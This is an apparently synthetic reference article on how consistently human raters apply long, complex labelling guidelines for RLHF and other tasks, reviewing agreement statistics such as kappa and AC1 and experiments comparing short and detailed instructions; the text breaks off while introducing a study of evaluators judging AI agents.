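# How consistently human raters apply long and complex labelling guidelines

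## Labelling guidelines, raters and measures of agreement

Data labelling means attaching a judgement to an item, such as whether a post breaks a platform's policy or which of two chatbot replies is better. Rater is the general word for a person who does this work, though employers also use annotator, labeller, coder, assessor and reviewer. Raters follow a guideline, a written document that sets out how to label and can be anywhere from a paragraph to hundreds of pages long. Each guideline consists of clauses, which may be definitions, exceptions or rulings on one type of case. AI developers train models on the resulting labels, so a clause that raters misread can affect how a model behaves.

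### From a clause to a trained model

Take an invented guideline for a chatbot that answers health questions:

1. A response must not state a dose of any medicine.
2. A response may, however, repeat the dose on the packet of a non-prescription medicine.
3. Clause 2 does not apply if the medicine is for a child under two. The response must then send the user to a pharmacist or doctor.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. For example, a parent writes that their daughter has had a fever since last night, mentions that she was happy at her first birthday party a month ago, and asks how much children's paracetamol to give her. Response A clearly and kindly repeats the dose on the packet. Response B gives no dose and tells the parent to ring a pharmacist and have the child's weight ready.

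The guideline requires B because the child is thirteen months old. But the age is mentioned in an aside about a party, and a rater in a hurry sees a non-prescription medicine, remembers clause 2 and picks A, which also looks more helpful. This is an edge case, an item on which the obvious label and the required label may differ, or on which clauses conflict. A rater who has forgotten everything after clause 1 correctly picks B here, but will mislabel a later item about an adult with a headache.

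The label does not show which of these things happened. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters in most prescriptive projects do not record which clauses they relied on, so no one can trace a label back to the guideline behind it. The only exception it reports is a project on antisemitism in which raters had to name the clause that applied to each item.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a developer typically buys labels from a data company, and the two agree on instructions full of corner cases and priorities before the raters start. The raters often mark their preference between two responses, A and B, on a scale of several points. Early work at Anthropic used eight, running from strongly A to strongly B. Training then usually keeps only which response won, so a slight preference for A counts as much as a strong one.

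Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the remaining steps. Where several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model on the labels. This second model scores responses, and it is trained to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the AI model until it tends to produce high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the AI model directly on the labelled pairs, but they depend just as much on the labels.

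One wrong label on the paracetamol pair would hardly matter. But if most raters miss clause 3 most of the time, the reward model learns to give high scores to responses that include packet doses for infants, and the finished model may behave as if the guidelines had no clause 3.

AI models now supply many of these comparisons. Lambert reports that academic studies find such synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories have not disclosed how they mix the two.

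### Agreement and kappa

Developers usually have no answer key for checking whether raters followed the guideline. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that the usual substitute is to test whether the labelling process is reproducible. Several people independently label the same items using the same written guideline, and the developer compares the results. Agreement is the share of items to which they give the same label.

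Percentage agreement is misleading when one label is rare. In an example from Artstein, raters search about 19,000 words of text for places where a gene's name changes, which account for about 200 of the words. Two raters could each mark 200 words, with none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

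Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as that rater really used them. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. (Several coefficients share the name. This is Cohen's, for two raters.)

Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot responses against a guideline. Each calls 90 compliant, and they agree on 84. Those figures fix the whole table:

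| | Rater 2: compliant | Rater 2: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: compliant | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater 1: violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both raters would say "compliant" by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the responses and "violation" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

That kappa is very low for two people who agree 84% of the time, because violations are rare. When nearly everything is compliant, two raters labelling at random at the same rates would agree on 82 responses in 100. These two gained only 2 of the 18 points possible above chance. Had each rater called half the responses compliant, the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68. At least one rater flagged 18 responses, but both flagged only 2 (bottom right of the table), which shows the problem more directly.

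The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, analysed the verdicts of two veterinary examiners who judged from the left eye whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because almost every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common but the examiners still agreed on 53 dogs, kappa rose to 0.77. In the original data, agreement on the "unfit" verdict alone, which ignores the dogs both examiners passed, was 22%. The same calculation gives 20% for violations in the table above.

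Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out one complaint, that raters may call most items compliant because they correctly recognise that most are, and that kappa does not credit this expertise. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found a kappa of 0.04 alongside 84% agreement. They recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, because its estimate of chance agreement falls as one label comes to dominate. AC1 for the table above is 0.80.

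The same 100 responses yield 0.11 or 0.80, depending on the coefficient. For long guidelines the lower number is probably the better warning, since many of their clauses cover rare cases and the raters in the table mostly did not flag the same ones. In the data of Zec and colleagues, one of the three evaluators never used the rarer label, while the others used it 4 and 6 times in 57, and AC1 was still 0.88. Their objection does show that kappas from datasets with different shares of violations are hard to compare. It is sensible to report agreement on the rare label separately, alongside whichever coefficient is used.

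Raters can agree fairly well overall and still be unable to make a particular distinction reliably. Artstein describes four raters who scored, from 1 to 5, how coherent a computer character's replies were. Their overall score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.79, just short of the 0.8 that researchers in the field conventionally accept as reliable. Alpha was also 0.79 on replies that addressed the question, but it was 0.10 on replies that dodged it, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell that dodges were generally less coherent than answers, which raised the overall score, but they could not reliably tell a better dodge from a worse one. The same problem can occur with a guideline that has many easy items and a few edge cases.

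### What disagreement can mean, and what agreement can hide

Suppose ten raters split over the paracetamol pair. Some may have misread a line or clicked the wrong button, and would choose correctly if asked again. These slips are random error, meaning departures from the guideline in no particular direction, and adding raters reduces their effect. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of slipping, the majority of three is wrong only about 10% of the time.

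Many of the raters may instead have stopped reading at clause 2. This would be a systematic error, a departure from the guidelines that many raters share. Such errors often come from a heuristic, a shortcut that a rater uses in place of the written rule, such as "packet doses are fine" or "the longer answer is better". Voting makes this worse. If each rater has a 70% chance of missing clause 3, the majority of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a bigger panel would be wrong even more often.

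Raters can also disagree when neither has made an error. If the parent in the prompt wrote only "my little one" and gave no age, the guideline would not settle whether clause 3 applies, and two careful raters with every clause in front of them could reach opposite labels. More care would not resolve the disagreement. The raters would need adjudication, which settles it through discussion, an expert's decision or a new ruling added to the guideline.

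A low kappa does little to distinguish these situations. Having raters label some items twice can help, because it measures self-consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same item the same label both times. A rater who slips at random will often change the label, while a rater who uses a fixed heuristic will repeat the mistake.

There is some evidence that the inconsistency in preference data is systematic rather than random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors should mostly have cancelled out. The study tested whether the ratings expressed real preferences, not whether raters followed guidelines, so it provides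 little evidence about the cause of the inconsistency.

Reproducibility is necessary for correct labels but not sufficient. If all ten raters stop at clause 2, agreement on the paracetamol pair is 100%, but the label is wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by pushing raters towards superficial judgements.

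The more direct check is to compare raters' labels with those of the people who wrote the guideline. OpenAI did this when hiring raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human preferences. Coyne recounts that candidates who agreed with the researchers' labels less than 75% of the time were unlikely to pass the screening. This check still depends on the choice of test items, because raters who know only the general rule will pass a test with few edge cases.

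### Rules, standards and whose view counts

Some clauses leave the rater more to decide than others, and lawyers describe the difference as one between rules and standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule because the lawmaker has fixed its content before anyone drives. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because somebody has to decide what counts as excessive after the driving is done. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice between them in terms of costs, and Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, applied the idea to labelling. Rules take more work to write, which is worthwhile when people must apply them repeatedly to similar cases. "A child under two" is a rule, while "Be tactful with worried parents" would be a standard.

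Whether a guideline is a rule or a standard doesn't determine its length. Kaplow, both in that article and in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separated how finely a law distinguishes between cases from whether it does so in advance. "No doses, ever" is a rule, and a very short one. It also forbids harmless answers, so the invented guideline has clause 2. Clause 2 lets through a dangerous answer, so there is also a clause 3. Each added clause makes the guideline more accurate on paper but gives the rater one more thing to remember.

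Standards spare raters that burden but leave more to their interpretation. Laux and colleagues suggest that a rater working under a standard may over time turn it into a simpler private rule, for example that any image of a bleeding person depicts violence. Such a rater could be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with a colleague who had settled on a different rule.

Whether that disagreement is a fault depends on what the developer wanted. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one view set by the guideline. Disagreement over a descriptive question, such as "Do you find this reply offensive?", shows that people's views differ. When raters disagree over a prescriptive question, such as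 "Does this reply break clause 3?", either somebody misapplied the guideline or the guideline was inadequate.

Real projects are not always clear about which they are doing. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were training the model towards their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. But Coyne points out that the instructions also told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so raters had to guess whether to apply the company's idea of harm, their own, or the public's. He thinks such vagueness may partly explain why agreement in this field is so often low. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters who are given preferences to follow do so or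 fall back on their own values.

This reference concerns prescriptive labelling, in which the guideline is supposed to determine the label, so it makes sense to ask how consistently people apply it. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guideline covers every item and that raters must use personal judgement for items it doesn't cover. They add that long and complex guidelines may require extra training, and that raters need enough time on each item to consult them.

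## Experiments that change the instructions

Comparing labelling projects is a poor way to find out whether long guidelines are hard to apply, because projects with different guidelines also have different items. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) covers four tasks done by raters from a professional annotation company. On the task with the longest guideline, about 27,500 characters, at least four raters chose the same label for only 45% of the items. But those items were also by far the longest, averaging 2,700 characters against 22 to 261 in the other tasks. Agreement was highest, at 86%, under the second-longest guideline.

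A better method is to give comparable raters different instructions for labelling the same items. Few researchers have done this. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, wrote that there was little evidence about how particular features of a task's design affect the results, and later projects have often not studied the question. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares experts, students, crowd workers and an AI model as raters, assumes that clear instructions reduced errors but does not test this assumption.

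### A short definition or a full guideline

Röttger and colleagues, who distinguished between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in Britain to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions. The second used a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. The third applied a detailed guideline, which they opened through a link.

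The definition did not improve agreement. Agreement was 74% among the raters who gave their opinions and 73% among those with the definition, and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.20 and 0.15. Raters within each group also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that those with the definition were still going by their own opinions. Under the detailed guideline, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.78.

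The figures imply that one label made up roughly four-fifths of the answers in every group, so a change in label frequencies does not explain the higher kappa.

The researchers chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so there was a lot for a guideline to settle. An ordinary sample would contain more obvious posts and would probably show a smaller gap. Raters with the guideline were also told in the question to disregard their personal feelings, while raters with the definition were not, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, though it seems unlikely that twenty people would all misread the guideline in the same way on so many posts.

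An earlier paper, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), also found that a short definition did not consistently raise agreement. In its experiment, 56 people saw 20 German tweets about refugees. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 of them, chosen at random, and the other 31 saw no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups on every question.

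The definition did change people's answers, however. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% among those who did not. They also nearly always answered "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" the same way. A clause in the guidelines can therefore change a group's labels without making its members agree more about which items the clause covers.

### Rules or a standard

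Laux and colleagues directly compared rules with standards. They had 307 people from an online labour platform label the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. Each person received one of three randomly assigned sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout.

The standard was a single sentence requiring that wheelchair users could enter without another person's help. The full rules required an entrance without steps, allowed a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm, and required any ramp to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. The incomplete rules allowed a "small" doorstep without giving a height, and left out the handrail.

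| Instructions | Approximate length | Accuracy | Images raters had trouble with | Raters who said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 words | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |
| Incomplete rules | 35 words | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
| Full rules | 75 words | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |

The paper gives the advantage of full rules over the standard as 14% in some places, 13 percentage points in another and 24 percentage points in a table caption. The group averages differ by 10.7 percentage points, or 14% more correct labels. The regression coefficient of 0.13 is consistent with this, because the size of the constant indicates that the model predicts the logarithm of accuracy.

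Half the raters could also earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if they got at least eight of ten randomly chosen images right. This raised average accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, and the effect was clear only among raters with the full rules, who reached 86.7%. The bonus also slowed raters more than the rules did. They took 3.14 seconds per image with a bonus and 2.47 without, compared with 2.95 under the full rules and 2.56 under the standard. Raters with incomplete rules took about as long as those with full rules, but were little more accurate than those given the standard.

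Most of the benefit was on the harder images, which showed entrances with a barrier. Accuracy on these was 60% under the standard and 76% under the full rules, so raters given three short rules still got about a quarter of them wrong. Accuracy on barrier-free entrances ranged from 86% under the standard without a bonus to 95% under the full rules with one.

The main objection is that the researchers used the full rules to decide which labels were correct. A rater given the standard who accepted a gentle ramp with no handrail was marked wrong, although many wheelchair users might manage it. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling people the criterion. Laux and colleagues reply that raters who knew the criterion still made mistakes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. That is a reasonable answer for prescriptive labelling, but the experiment can't show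 that rules improve anyone's judgement of accessibility.

The researchers suggest that raters gradually turn a standard into a simpler private rule, but they have not shown that this happens. Raters sped up as they worked, and the researchers think private rules may be part of the reason, but practice alone would also make raters faster. A direct test would be to check whether each rater's labels under the standard came to follow some simple feature of the photographs, such as whether there was any step at all.

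### More text, and then pictures

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) compared three fairly short sets of instructions, of 168, 446 and 961 words. Raters traced every surgical instrument in still frames from videos of keyhole surgery.

The 168-word version defined an instrument and covered common situations. The 446-word version added counterexamples, such as bandages and needles, and rulings on unusual cases. One addition works much like clause 3 of the invented health guideline. In both versions, raters were to treat a hole in an instrument as part of the instrument, but the longer one made an exception for a trocar, the hollow tube through which surgeons insert their other tools, when the camera is inside it. The 961-word version kept all this and illustrated it with annotated pictures.

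Four professional labelling companies supplied 156 raters, and 708 more came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each rater worked with only one version of the instructions. The study's 14,040 images are copies of 234 different frames, each of which went to four raters per version at each of the five providers. The researchers hand-picked about half the frames to cover particular conditions, most of them difficulties such as motion blur, poor light and crossed instruments.

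The researchers counted a severe error whenever a rater's outlines missed an instrument completely. Lengthening the text from 168 to 446 words made no significant difference to severe errors. The median change across the five providers was a 0.4% increase, with changes ranging from a 32% decrease to a 15% increase. With pictures, severe errors fell at every provider compared with the 446-word version, by a median of 33.9% (range 13.6% to 52.3%). In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the shortest text (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50).

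The improvement was mainly on difficult images, and it came from raters finding instruments that others had missed. Once a rater had found an instrument, the version of the instructions did not significantly affect how well the outline fitted.

The type of rater mattered more than the instructions. A professional's odds of a severe error were about a tenth of a crowd worker's. The pictures also helped crowd workers least in avoiding severe errors, perhaps because each labelled only four images, compared with 72 for each professional, and had little reason to study 16 slides first.

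The gain from the illustrated instructions may have come from the worked examples in their captions as much as from the pictures. The illustrated version contained 515 more words than the plain extended text. Many of these were in captions that applied a rule to a particular frame, for example by pointing out that a marked object was a needle and so did not count. The order of the conditions is another weakness, because each provider completed the shortest version first and the illustrated one last, with breaks of at least ten days. Anything else that changed over those weeks would look like an effect of the instructions. The task was also unusually visual. A photograph can show a rater what a half-hidden grasper looks like, but a clause about tact has no obvious equivalent.

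Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional raters at five labelling companies and kept 298 replies after removing careless ones. Respondents named unclear instructions as the leading cause of problems in their co-workers' daily work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor images (45%). Most wanted the people who write instructions to spend more time on them. They also believed that extensive text, written examples and pictures improve understanding. The experiment supported this belief for pictures but not for text alone. Laux and colleagues cite this research as evidence that denser instructions raise accuracy, but the experiment showed this only for instructions with pictures.

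### Five pages of guidance on legal documents

A much larger increase in detail also produced no clear gain, though the evidence is limited. *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012) used documents from the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise modelled on the search for evidence before a lawsuit. In such a search, a senior lawyer decides what counts as relevant and junior reviewers apply that decision to thousands of documents, so a reviewer who disagrees with the senior lawyer has made an error.

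For one batch of documents, the raters had only a one-sentence description of the topic, which covered anything about altering, destroying or keeping documents. For another, they had a five-page guideline that the senior lawyer had written after dozens of hours working with teams on the topic. It listed criteria, such as that the alteration of a document had to be non-routine, and gave sample sentences from relevant documents. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, a talk about the experiment, reports these kappas:

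| | One-sentence topic | Five-page guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 0.519 | 0.528 |
| Rater 1 and the official labels | 0.454 | 0.555 |
| Rater 2 and the official labels | 0.710 | 0.637 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. A smaller pilot on another topic also found no significant effect, although both of its raters agreed less with the official labels when they had the detailed version.

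The only two raters were final-year high-school students on an internship, apparently Webber's two co-authors. Each batch contained about 234 documents. Webber had calculated that 215 would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.23 in kappa, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One student moved towards the lawyer and the other moved away, and with only two raters, nobody can say which was typical. More documents would not have solved that problem. Webber warns that the result may not hold for other topics, guidelines or raters.

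At the end, the students went back over both batches and discussed them together. Their kappa with each other rose to at least 0.95, but neither student's kappa with the official labels, which reflected the lawyer's view of relevance, was above 0.69.

Webber suggests that the guideline may have failed to help either because the lawyer couldn't put the idea of relevance fully into writing or because the students couldn't keep so many instructions in mind. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for opposite remedies.

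Sadeghi, Blanco and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Re-finding Difficulty from User Query Logs*, studied the same question and got the opposite result. Their 12 raters read records of pairs of web searches and judged whether the user was looking for a page they had found before, and whether the second search was difficult. Half the raters worked from initial guidelines and half from detailed ones. Two raters had written the detailed guidelines by labelling a sample together and recording the instructions and examples they came up with.

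Agreement about difficulty rose from 51% to 59% among inexperienced raters and from 61% to 79% among raters who had done the task before. Both increases were significant. On the easier question of whether the user was looking for the same page, the detailed guidelines raised agreement among inexperienced raters from 83% to 99%.

However, each combination of guideline and experience had only three raters. One unusual rater affects two of the three pairs in such a group, so differences between people could account for a good part of the gap. Agreement also started at 51%, which is about what tossing a coin would produce on a question with two answers, so almost any shared advice might have improved it.

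### The closest experiments to preference labelling

None of these raters was choosing between two chatbot responses. The closest task was in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), where participants said which of two short paths they preferred. A vehicle had taken each path across a simple game map, gaining or losing points along the way.

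The researchers trained some participants to prefer the path that had collected more points, and others in a harder rule that also counts the points the vehicle could still earn from where the path ended. A control group learned the game but no rule. Each group had ten people, assigned at random, and each person labelled 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought labels significantly closer to the rule taught. Rewording the question without any training also had some effect, but it was significant only for certain rules in certain settings.

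In a follow-up, participants learned a rule on the original game and then had to apply it in a new one with different scoring. Only the easier rule carried over. Participants taught the harder rule also reported more trouble concentrating and following it. The researchers suspect that learning a demanding rule and then a new game tired them out.

This is some evidence that the difficulty of a rule matters even when people have only one rule to apply. Preference raters regularly face something similar when they learn a clause from a few examples and then apply it to an unfamiliar conversation. But unlike the tactfulness of a reply to a worried parent, a path on a game map has an exact score, so participants could in principle calculate the right answer.

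*CQA-Eval* (2025) varied the size of what experts judged rather than the detail of the guideline. Experts evaluated answers to clinical questions in either a coarse or a fine-grained format, and the better format depended on which quality they were rating. The fine-grained format suited correctness, while agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low in both. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) edited the scoring instructions, by adding context and examples among other changes, but gave the edited versions only to AI models. The human scores came from existing datasets made with the original instructions.

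### How far the results fit together

The experiments only partly support the idea that a few clear rules help, further prose adds little, and examples help on edge cases.

The best evidence for clear rules comes from Laux and colleagues. Their incomplete rules were twice as long as the standard instructions but barely improved on them, so the particular content missing from the incomplete version seems to have mattered. The two-part definition of hate speech brought no improvement, although it also looks like a clear rule. It left raters to decide what "abusive" meant, which was probably what they already disagreed about.

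The claim that further prose adds little fits the surgical images and the legal documents, but not the hate speech experiment, where replacing a short definition with a detailed guideline raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. Perhaps extra text helps when it settles a question that raters have been answering differently. People had already disagreed about the Twitter posts, and a guideline could specify how to label them. In the surgical frames, the severe errors were instruments that raters had failed to pick out, often in dark or crowded images, and more text does not make an instrument easier to see.

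The legal experiment fits this explanation less well, since the five-page guideline did narrow the topic and agreement still didn't improve. But the experiment had only two raters, so its result is weak evidence either way. The explanation was also proposed after the results were known. To test it, researchers would have to record which questions divide raters under a short guideline, add clauses on only some of those questions, and see whether agreement improves only on the ones the new clauses address. Ideally, raters would also name the clause they relied on for each label.

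None of the experiments that compared shorter and longer guidelines added only examples to a written guideline, so the evidence on examples is weaker than it first appears. Rädsch and colleagues' result is strong for pictures, but the pictures came with extra text. Sadeghi and colleagues added examples and instructions together. Webber's five pages included sample sentences and brought no clear benefit. According to Huynh and colleagues, Wu and Quinn found that concrete examples improve accuracy specifically when raters lack knowledge relevant to the task, so examples could plausibly help a newcomer more than an experienced rater.

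All of these instructions were also short by industry standards. The longest with a stated length ran to five pages, while Röttger and colleagues mention a leaked 300-page Facebook guideline for moderators. The tasks were often brief as well. Laux and colleagues' raters finished in under five minutes on average and could see the rules the whole time, so they never had to remember a rule from weeks earlier or search for it among hundreds of others. No experiment here found that more detail made labels significantly worse, but these results are very weak evidence about the effect of 100-page guidelines.

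No published experiment appears to have tested how the length of a guideline affects the way raters apply it in preference labelling. The simplest design would randomly assign raters to 2-, 20- or 100-page versions of the same clauses, with the longer versions adding only explanation and examples. A separate comparison would keep the preference pairs the same and increase the number of clauses, to see whether raters still apply a particular rule, such as one about children under two, when it is one of 200. The guideline's writers would have to label the pairs first, and the pairs would have to include enough edge cases to score each important clause separately. If most pairs were easy, the 2-page and 100-page groups could have almost the same overall accuracy even if one of them had missed the rule about children under two every time.

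## Agreement measured under long rulebooks

Evidence on guidelines more demanding than those in the experiments comes from projects that measured agreement among raters who all followed the same guideline. These figures can't show how much of the disagreement the guideline caused, but they show how much trained raters can disagree when using the same rules.

### What goes with high agreement

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) collected 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of language labelling. The raters' tasks included choosing which dictionary meaning a word had in a sentence, marking stress and intonation in recorded speech, and writing down individual speech sounds. Agreement averaged 81% but ranged from 13% to 100%.

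Training went with higher agreement:

| Training | Average agreement | Agreement figures | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive (two days or more, or described as extensive) | 86% | 28 | 5 |
| Light (a day or less, or described as short) | 75% | 40 | 7 |
| None | 70% | 32 | 11 |

Only about a third of the studies reported whether raters were trained, so this comparison uses less than a third of the data. The projects also decided for themselves whether to train their raters, and a team that pays for several days of training probably also takes more care with its guideline.

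Agreement also varied with a project's purpose. It averaged 86% where researchers wanted labels for building or testing software, and 74% in studies of reliability itself, which often used untrained raters. Bayerl and Paul suspect that teams keep working on agreement until it reaches the level their field expects, and that teams building training sets don't report figures below about 80%. A high published figure may therefore reflect the level at which a team stopped working on agreement rather than how easily its raters agreed.

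Agreement was lower in projects with more categories to choose from. The size of this effect is slightly uncertain because the paper's results table gives a coefficient of −0.09 for the number of categories and −0.28 for the number of raters, while its text gives the reverse. The text is probably right. In separate analyses of the three kinds of task, the coefficients for categories were −0.29, −0.21 and −0.22, which fit an overall value of −0.28 much better, and the sample sizes also match the text. With a coefficient of −0.28, the number of categories accounts for about 8% of the variation in agreement, compared with less than 1% if the coefficient is −0.09.

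Part of this effect is due to chance. Two people labelling at random agree half the time with two equally common labels, and a tenth of the time with ten. Bayerl and Paul could not separate the effect of chance from the strain of keeping more categories in mind, though they are confident that the strain is real.

The number of possible answers is also different from the number of rules a rater must consult to choose one. A content moderator with a 300-page policy may have only two options, and a preference rater usually has to say only which response is better and by how much. The meta-analysis is about the number of answers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding rules.

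Bayerl and Paul also compared experts with novices, most of them linguistics students. Agreement averaged 81% among experts and among novices, and 78% in groups that mixed the two. In the work on intonation the difference was significant, with 78% agreement in mixed groups and 87% in unmixed ones. There, experts and novices seem to have been equally consistent among themselves but to have followed somewhat different standards.

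### Rulebooks in law and medicine

A company choosing a supplier of document reviewers ran one of the larger tests of people applying the same manual. Barnett and Godjevac analysed the results in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* Document reviewers do the work that Webber's students imitated, marking as "responsive" the files that a company may have to hand over in a lawsuit. Five suppliers and two law firms each had 6 to 17 lawyers review the same 28,209 documents. Every team received about three hours of training on the subject, a review protocol, a coding manual and a binder of background material. The teams labelled each email and its attachments together as a family, which was responsive if any document in it was.

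All seven teams gave the same label to 43% of the 12,130 families that remained after Barnett and Godjevac removed faulty records. Pairs of legal teams agreed on 75% of families on average, with a range from 66% to 85%. Unanimous agreement is lower because a single dissenting team prevents it. In the meta-analysis, studies with more than two raters also averaged higher agreement when researchers compared raters in pairs (81%) than when they required everyone to agree (62%).

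The published kappas for these pairs range from 0.34 to 0.70. One, printed as 0.41, looks like a copying error, because the two teams' label counts and 67% agreement imply a kappa of about 0.27.

The share of families marked responsive ranged from 23% for the strictest team to 54% for the most generous. These two teams disagreed about roughly 4,180 families, and the published counts imply that the generous team marked all but about 200 of those responsive. It also marked about 93% of the families that the strict team had marked responsive. The two teams seem to have had similar ideas about which documents were more relevant but set very different thresholds for responsiveness.

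This fits Barnett and Godjevac's explanation that relevance comes in degrees, but every reviewer has to turn it into a yes or a no. Three hours of training was supposed to teach all the teams to use the same cutoff, and evidently did not. The same could easily happen with a clause telling chatbots not to be "overly" cautious, since raters might rank a set of responses identically and still disagree about which ones break the rule.

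The client hoped to grade the suppliers against labels from its own law firm. When that produced no clear winner, it obtained a second set from another firm, then concluded that neither set was accurate enough to serve as an answer key. Barnett and Godjevac worked for a company with an e-discovery business and recommend using software to sort the easier documents, so they had some interest in stressing human inconsistency. But they cite a 2010 study by Roitblat and colleagues in which two other teams matched an earlier review on 76% and 72% of documents, very close to Barnett and Godjevac's own average.

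Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, asks its reviewers to judge how likely flaws in a clinical trial are to have biased the result. Its current tool for this, RoB 2, has 22 questions in five areas: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* explains that algorithms then help reviewers turn the answers into a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk, first for each area and then overall.

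Minozzi and colleagues (2020) were the first to study how consistently people use RoB 2. *The composite quality score* gives their Fleiss' kappa for the overall verdict as 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreement on the separate areas ranged from slight to moderate (conventionally, kappas between 0 and 0.6) and that even experienced reviewers found the tool difficult. A later team reached only 0.42 after extensive joint training.

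Lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* also cites Crocker and colleagues, whose assessments averaged almost six hours of staff time per study, far longer than a preference rater could spend on a pair of responses.

Overall agreement may be low partly because the verdict depends on separate judgments in five areas. Suppose two reviewers agree on each area 85% of the time, and their disagreements in different areas are independent. They will agree on all five areas for only 44% of trials. Overall agreement need not fall that far, because reviewers who disagree on some areas can still reach the same overall verdict for different reasons.

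Agreement depends on the content of the questions as well as their number. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* examined the tool that RoB 2 replaced, comparing Cochrane authors' judgements of 109 physical therapy trials with those of outside reviewers. Kappa was 0.02 for the overall judgement, and for individual areas it ranged from −0.04 on "other bias" to 0.62 on how the trial had generated its random sequence. To judge the random sequence, reviewers usually only have to check whether the published trial describes an acceptable method of randomising patients, whereas for "other bias" they have to think of anything else that might have gone wrong, so two careful people can easily reach different answers.

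### Whole policies and single rules for AI

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured agreement between two people who judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent dealt with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The raters saw the business's policy, the full conversation and a record of every change the agent made to the customer's data. For each conversation, they decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it unchanged.

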